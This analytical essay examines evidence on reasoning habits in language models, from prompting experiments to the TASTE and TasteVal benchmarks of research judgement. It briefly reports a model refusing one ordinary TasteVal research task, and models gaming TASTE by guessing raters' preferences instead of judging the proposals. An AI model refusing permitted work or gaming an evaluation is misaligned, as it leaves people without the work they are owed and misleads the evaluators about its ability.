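Changing a behaviour tests its effect better than counting it does, as the priming experiments in Countdown showed. Nyandwi and colleagues tried this by giving Qwen3-4B-Thinking different instructions. In one prompt, they asked it to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant domain knowledge and notice missing information. In another, they asked it to express doubt at every step.

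| Test | High-lift prompt | No extra prompt | Doubt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics questions | 62.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 49.8% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

The differences from the unprompted model were statistically significant on the two mathematics tests but not on GPQA. This may be because a reminder to use the right knowledge helps less when the model lacks that knowledge, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

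It also cannot show which behaviour produced the gains. On MATH-500, the high-lift prompt raised calibrated confidence by only 3.4 points, while use of domain knowledge rose by 8.0 points and expressed doubt fell by 21.2. On the MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy improved even though doubt rose slightly. *InjectRBP* (2026) also reports that injecting patterns of reasoning behaviour can raise accuracy by up to 8.67% without retraining. This is evidence that patterns of behaviour affect accuracy, but not that any single habit does.

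### The pattern before reinforcement learning

To see when the pattern arises, Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3-7B from before its reinforcement learning stage. Think-SFT was trained on long reasoning traces, and Instruct-SFT on more direct answers. On MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, Think-SFT corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, tested hypotheses in 22.7% and expressed doubt in 33.1%. Instruct-SFT did each of these in 1.0% of traces. The lifts followed the usual pattern. In Think-SFT, they were +67.4 for calibrated confidence, +16.4 for self-correction and −16.3 for doubt.

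Reinforcement learning on OLMo-3 therefore cannot have created these habits. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), Think-SFT was trained on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces written largely by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have shaped its habits before OLMo-3 learned them from its traces.

The same report gives scores after each later stage. Preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two responses.

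| Test | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| IFEval | 77.9% | 75.9% | 88.2% |
| MMLU | 74.9% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| GPQA | 45.8% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% |

The model had most of its mathematical ability before reinforcement learning. That training helped most with following instructions, and its effect on the knowledge-heavy tests was mixed.

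Reinforcement learning can still change how often a model uses a habit and when. Kou and colleagues found that it more than doubled how often OLMo-3 wrote "wait". *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* steered base models towards reasoning behaviours they could already produce, using a classifier to choose when to trigger each one. This closed about 76% of the gap between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit of that training may come from better timing.

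The OLMo-3 developers trained Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also describe in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. Nyandwi and colleagues do not mention this and describe the two versions as sharing a base model. Instruct-SFT had therefore learned to write long reasoning traces and then largely stopped doing so. In a test on an intermediate version, starting from the thinking model raised the average score by 3.3 points. Some benefit of the earlier training survived without the visible habits, though it could have come from the additional problems and facts in that training.

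Maniparambil and colleagues started their puzzle experiment from Instruct-SFT, which had already been trained on more than 850,000 mathematics examples with reasoning traces. The puzzles may have revived habits that the model first learned on mathematics, which also weakens the evidence that habits transfer from puzzles to mathematics.

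## Dilemmas and research choices: when judgement is what is missing

Judgements have no answer key, so researchers must test them either by comparing a model's choice with someone else's or by acting on the choice and measuring what happens. Models look much better by the second method. The best of 19 models was barely above chance at choosing between research proposals when scored against experts' preferences. But when models could run experiments and see the results, the best one used its computing time more efficiently than the best human attempts. Prompting capable models to work through dilemmas in a set order raised their scores, although their answers were scored against another model's.

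### Twenty-eight elements and a scale of problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, drew on cognitive science to list 28 elements of reasoning. The November 2026 revision of their paper, the source of the figures below, looks for these elements in 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The elements fall into four groups:

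- four properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout, such as not contradicting itself
- five controls over the reasoning itself, such as choosing a strategy, managing goals and assessing what one knows
- seven ways of organising information, such as by cause or by order in time
- twelve operations, including verification, backtracking, backward chaining and attending to the relevant details

The list separates verification, such as rechecking a sum, from evaluation, which means considering whether the whole approach is working. A person who wonders whether sums are the right way to tackle the problem is evaluating.

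The team sorted problems along a scale based on the work of David Jonassen, who studied how people learn to solve problems. Algorithms, story problems and rule application are at the well-structured end, where the goal and the method are clear. Decisions, troubleshooting and diagnosis are in the middle. Case analysis, design and dilemmas are at the ill-structured end. The team defines dilemmas as situations with contradictory positions and no clearly satisfactory solution.

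Only 539 of the 10,597 text problems were ill-structured. The main collection contained almost no dilemmas, so the team added 290 questions, mostly dilemmas, based on biomedical and geopolitical claims.

GPT-4.1 graded every answer against a reference, which was the known answer for problems that had a checkable one and a response written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for dilemmas. A "correct" answer to a dilemma is therefore one that GPT-4.1 judged favourably using Claude's response as the reference. This makes the average scores hard to compare between types of problem. They were 62.4% on well-structured problems, 51.7% on intermediate ones and 57.5% on ill-structured ones, but the gap between the last two does not show that dilemmas are easier than diagnosis.

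### What people keep doing and models drop

To compare people with models, Li and colleagues wrote ten story problems, ten diagnoses and ten case analyses, none of which needed expert knowledge. People and models both used fewer elements on the case analyses than on the story problems, but they cut back on different ones. The table's scores for single elements run from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for trace length.

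| Change from story problems to case analyses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All elements | −41% | −26% |
| Managing goals | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| Self-awareness | +0.11 | −0.16 |
| Verification and evaluation | Little change | Much less |

The researchers conclude that models monitor their reasoning where they can recompute an answer, while people monitor theirs more closely when they are uncertain. They link this to training with verifiable rewards, which reinforces checking on problems where checking works. The explanation is plausible, but checking less on a case analysis may also be reasonable, because checking an answer requires information independent of it, which a case analysis often doesn't provide.

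It is not obvious that models should copy people's habits either. Controls such as self-awareness took up 25% of the reasoning in human traces that led to wrong answers, compared with 17% in those that led to right ones. Some participants said they were not good at this type of problem. Judging by the published averages, about 38% of the human traces ended in an answer marked correct, against about 80% of the model traces. People's greater self-awareness on case analyses may have reflected their difficulty more than it helped them overcome it.

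The paper also uses the label "self-awareness" rather broadly. It defines self-awareness as assessing one's own knowledge and abilities and whether the task is solvable. One problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts and asks what is going wrong. A participant explained that the delays hurt because prompt replies helped them feel connected and reassured. The paper labels this explanation self-awareness, although it shows insight into the participant's feelings. A model has less reason to put itself in the position of the hurt friend, so some of the difference may come from the wording of the problems.

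Models most often began diagnosis problems with forward chaining, which means reasoning from the known facts towards an answer. They did this in 45% of those problems. The order of steps most closely associated with success began with picking out the relevant features of the problem. A model that started solving the texting problem straight away might suggest a polite way to complain before noticing that the friend was attentive in person.

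This is still a correlation, and on story problems the successful order also began with forward chaining.

### Prompting models to follow a successful order

Li and colleagues tested whether the order could help by turning it into instructions. They measured how strongly each element, and each link from one element to the next, was associated with success. The basic measure compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

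association = log [P(element and success) / (P(element) × P(success))]

If half of all traces contain an element, half succeed and 30% do both, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.25, or 1.2, and its logarithm is positive. An element unrelated to success would score 0. For each type of problem, the team started with the opening element most closely associated with success and repeatedly followed the most closely associated link, up to seven elements. The resulting sequence is a composite and may not match any single trace from beginning to end.

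Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each composite as plain instructions. The instructions for dilemmas were to isolate the competing positions, generate different ways to resolve the conflict and work out the consequences of each. The team placed the instructions before the question.

Fifteen models attempted 50 problems of each of 11 types. Half of each model's problems were ones it had originally got right and half were ones it had got wrong, so the test could show harm as well as improvement. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three groups of five models, ranked by accuracy without guidance.

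| Models | Well-structured problems | Case analysis | Design | Dilemmas | All 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.9 | +8.4 | +2.0 | +18.8 | +5.3 |
| Middle five | +4.7 | +3.6 | −3.6 | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| Weakest five | −2.7 | +5.6 | −6.4 | +3.2 | −3.6 |

Guidance raises the strongest models' scores by 9.7 points across the three ill-structured problem types, which is the paper's headline result. Most of that gain comes from dilemmas, where the five models together gave 47 more correct answers in 250 attempts. The gain on the other two types, case analysis and design, averages 5.2 points, slightly less than on well-structured problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that guidance raises scores on dilemmas, but weak evidence that it helps more on ill-structured problems in general.

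The weakest models lost accuracy overall, though not on dilemmas. The researchers suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding, so a weak model loses more from the disruption than it gains from the plan. There were large differences within these averages. DeepHermes-3, the study's least accurate model overall, gained 30 points on dilemmas and lost 36 on story problems.

The three models that lost most on dilemmas also all derive from models specialised in mathematics. Two are the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which lost 20 and 26 points. The third, DeepScaleR, is the smaller of these trained further on mathematics problems, and it lost 22. By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek also distilled from R1 gained 6 points, although it is close in size to the 7-billion one. Specialising a small model in mathematics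 may leave it less able to use advice about dilemmas, but three related models are too few to establish this, and each figure comes from only 50 problems.

### An unused habit or supplied judgement?

The researchers interpret the gains as evidence that capable models have useful ways of reasoning that they don't use unprompted. The design gives this interpretation some support. The instructions were the same for every dilemma, so they could not supply facts about a particular vaccine or border dispute. The instructions also prompted the models to use operations that they already performed in other traces.

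However, knowing which operations to perform, and in what order, is a large part of judgement, and the instructions specified both. Another model, o4-mini, had also already decided which questions were dilemmas and therefore which instructions applied. The experiment shows that capable models can carry out a method chosen for them, but it doesn't show that they have the judgement to recognise a dilemma and choose a suitable method unaided.

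Some of the 18.8 points may come from answers that had become more like Claude Sonnet 4.5's in structure or coverage. Claude's responses helped determine which traces on dilemmas counted as successful, and therefore which order the team extracted. It wrote the instructions too, and its responses were the standard for grading the results. GPT-4.1 may also rate an answer as more thorough when it sets out both positions and follows the consequences of each, even if its conclusion is no wiser.

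Two changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations. The first is to give models equally long instructions written for a different type of problem. If instructions for design problems helped just as much with dilemmas, the order of steps would not explain the gain. The second is to have people compare the final recommendations with the reasoning and headings removed. If they also preferred the guided answers, it would be much harder to attribute the gain to presentation.

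### Choosing between research proposals

Choosing a research project calls for a different kind of judgement, because a choice that sounds sensible may still lead nowhere. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them were assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both judgements.

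The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these labels 60% of the time. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which serves as an estimate of human performance. The commentary *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which is based on impressions from use rather than a controlled test, describes a related weakness in a newer model. It says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants.

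The scores are too uncertain to rank the models. If all 19 models in the study guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would probably score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. This comparison is rough, because the team averaged each model's results over two prompts and both orders of the proposals, and because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. Still, Fable 5's lead could easily be luck. The gap between a typical model and the human estimate is much harder to explain as luck.

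There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats. However, both formats use the same pairs of proposals, so the two results are not independent.

Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed effects. With both the examples and the scoring guide, Kimi K3 scored 66%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, down from 51% with the guide alone. The models' written justifications suggest that they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. These shortcuts can raise a model's score without making it a better judge of research.

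The models appeared to put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The scoring guide asked researchers not to focus on this, and the models saw the same guide. When both proposals answered the same question, fit with the question still appeared to drive 42% of the models' justifications. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs.

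In mathematics, an answer is correct if it meets every condition in the question, so checking it against those conditions works well. But a research proposal can fully answer its question and still be a poor use of four months. The models may have relied on the same kind of check where it was not enough, but the experiment cannot show whether they learned this habit from mathematics.

### Running the experiments

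*TASTE* has models judge proposals before anyone has tried them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) instead gives models a fixed research problem and lets them learn from experiments. Its eight tasks are in AI research, such as training language models and choosing their training data. The team keeps the actual tasks secret, but in its published example, the model being tested selects training text in nine languages so that a small model predicts new text as accurately as possible.

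To separate research judgement from programming skill, the team had the model under test describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding model and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task.

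The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert reached that score after 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its average on the other seven was similar, at 2.25.

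The comparison is demanding because it uses the best expert attempt, but it is also narrow, because the experts could not use AI to design experiments, everyone began with a problem someone else had chosen, and automatic scoring typically took less than ten minutes. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Efficient experimenters can be poor at predicting which idea will work. Suppose one researcher's ideas succeed 20% of the time and another's 40%. On average, the first needs five experiments to find a success and the second needs 2.5, so the second has a multiplier of 2. But if each had to choose a single idea without seeing any results, the first researcher's choice would fail 80% of the time and the second's 60%.

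The models also had weaknesses as experimenters. In the attempts the team reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A correct calculation in mathematics gives the same result every time, but experimenters need to know how much their results vary between repetitions. A model that generally checks its work can evidently still miss the check that a field requires.

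The models also didn't need original ideas to do well. An AI judge labelled 540 of the solutions they submitted and found no structural component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger solutions combined known components, as did 72% of the human solutions. The judge found none of the human solutions truly new either.

### Does feedback explain the difference?

One explanation for the contrast is that a model can check its expectations against the results of experiments, while a written proposal gives it no results to check against. Trying a bad idea in *TasteVal* uses some computing time, but the model can then abandon it, whereas a mistaken first impression in *TASTE* is likely to become the final answer.

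Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by making the feedback less direct. On four tasks, they withheld the scoring rule, the validation data and the validation scores. The models could still run experiments but had to work out how to measure progress.

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

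Both multipliers fell by half or more, as one would expect if clear feedback matters, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts' results came from the version with scores, so the last column does not compare models with people when neither can see scores.

When no check is available, making a good one is part of the judgement. Both models built their own test sets in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

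A separate test suggests that models can anticipate some experimental results, although they needed earlier results to do so. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the earlier results of the same attempt. A simple baseline predicted that each experiment would score the same as the last one. The best models closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the lowest error that random variation would allow.

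Feedback helps only if a model responds to it well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two cases in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate the questions behind unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both reports. The agents had dropped promising ideas on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. Their own AI reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and the experts knew that an AI had written the reports, but the cases suggest that a clear score is easier to learn from than criticism that calls for a new direction.

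Noisy labels are another possible explanation for the low scores in *TASTE*. Researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Even their confident judgements after discussion matched those of other researchers only 68% of the time before the team selected pairs with large score gaps. Researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that the raters or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

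A simple calculation shows how much the noise might matter. Assume that each pair has a truly better proposal, that the label and another researcher are equally likely to identify it, and that their errors are independent. If each is right with probability *p*, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% implies that *p* is about 87%. A model that matches 60% of such labels would be right about 64% of the time. Under these assumptions, noise lowers the model's score by about 4 points and the researchers' by about 10, so removing it would widen the gap. The calculation fails if researchers share mistaken preferences, or if some pairs have no better proposal.

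The transcripts of the researchers' discussions show why a better proposal may not always exist. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, caused 23% of the disagreements, and experiments could in principle settle many of those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently, which no experiment would settle. In 9% of cases one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 17% one had misread the proposal.

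The use of different leading models in the two benchmarks cannot explain the whole contrast, because some models were tested on both. Claude Opus 5 had a multiplier of 1.12 on the four *TasteVal* tasks in the table, slightly better than the experts, but its *TASTE* score was within the range expected from guessing.

The tests also cover different parts of research. *TASTE* depends heavily on judging whether a question is worth pursuing, whereas *TasteVal* supplies the question. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Choosing a question may be harder for models than designing a study, with or without feedback.

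The most informative next step would be to carry out both proposals in each *TASTE* pair and see which gave the more useful result. Researchers could then compare the models' choices with outcomes as well as opinions. They could also show some models the results of a small pilot experiment before asking them to choose. If the pilot results helped models much more than people, feedback would be a convincing explanation.

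Neither *TASTE* nor *TasteVal* isolates the effect of training on mathematics, because both tested finished models that were trained on much else too. Small models would probably score near chance on *TASTE* both before and after training on mathematics alone. *TasteVal* would be a better starting point for a direct test, because its scale is fine enough to measure even GPT-4, a 2023 model with a multiplier of 0.03.
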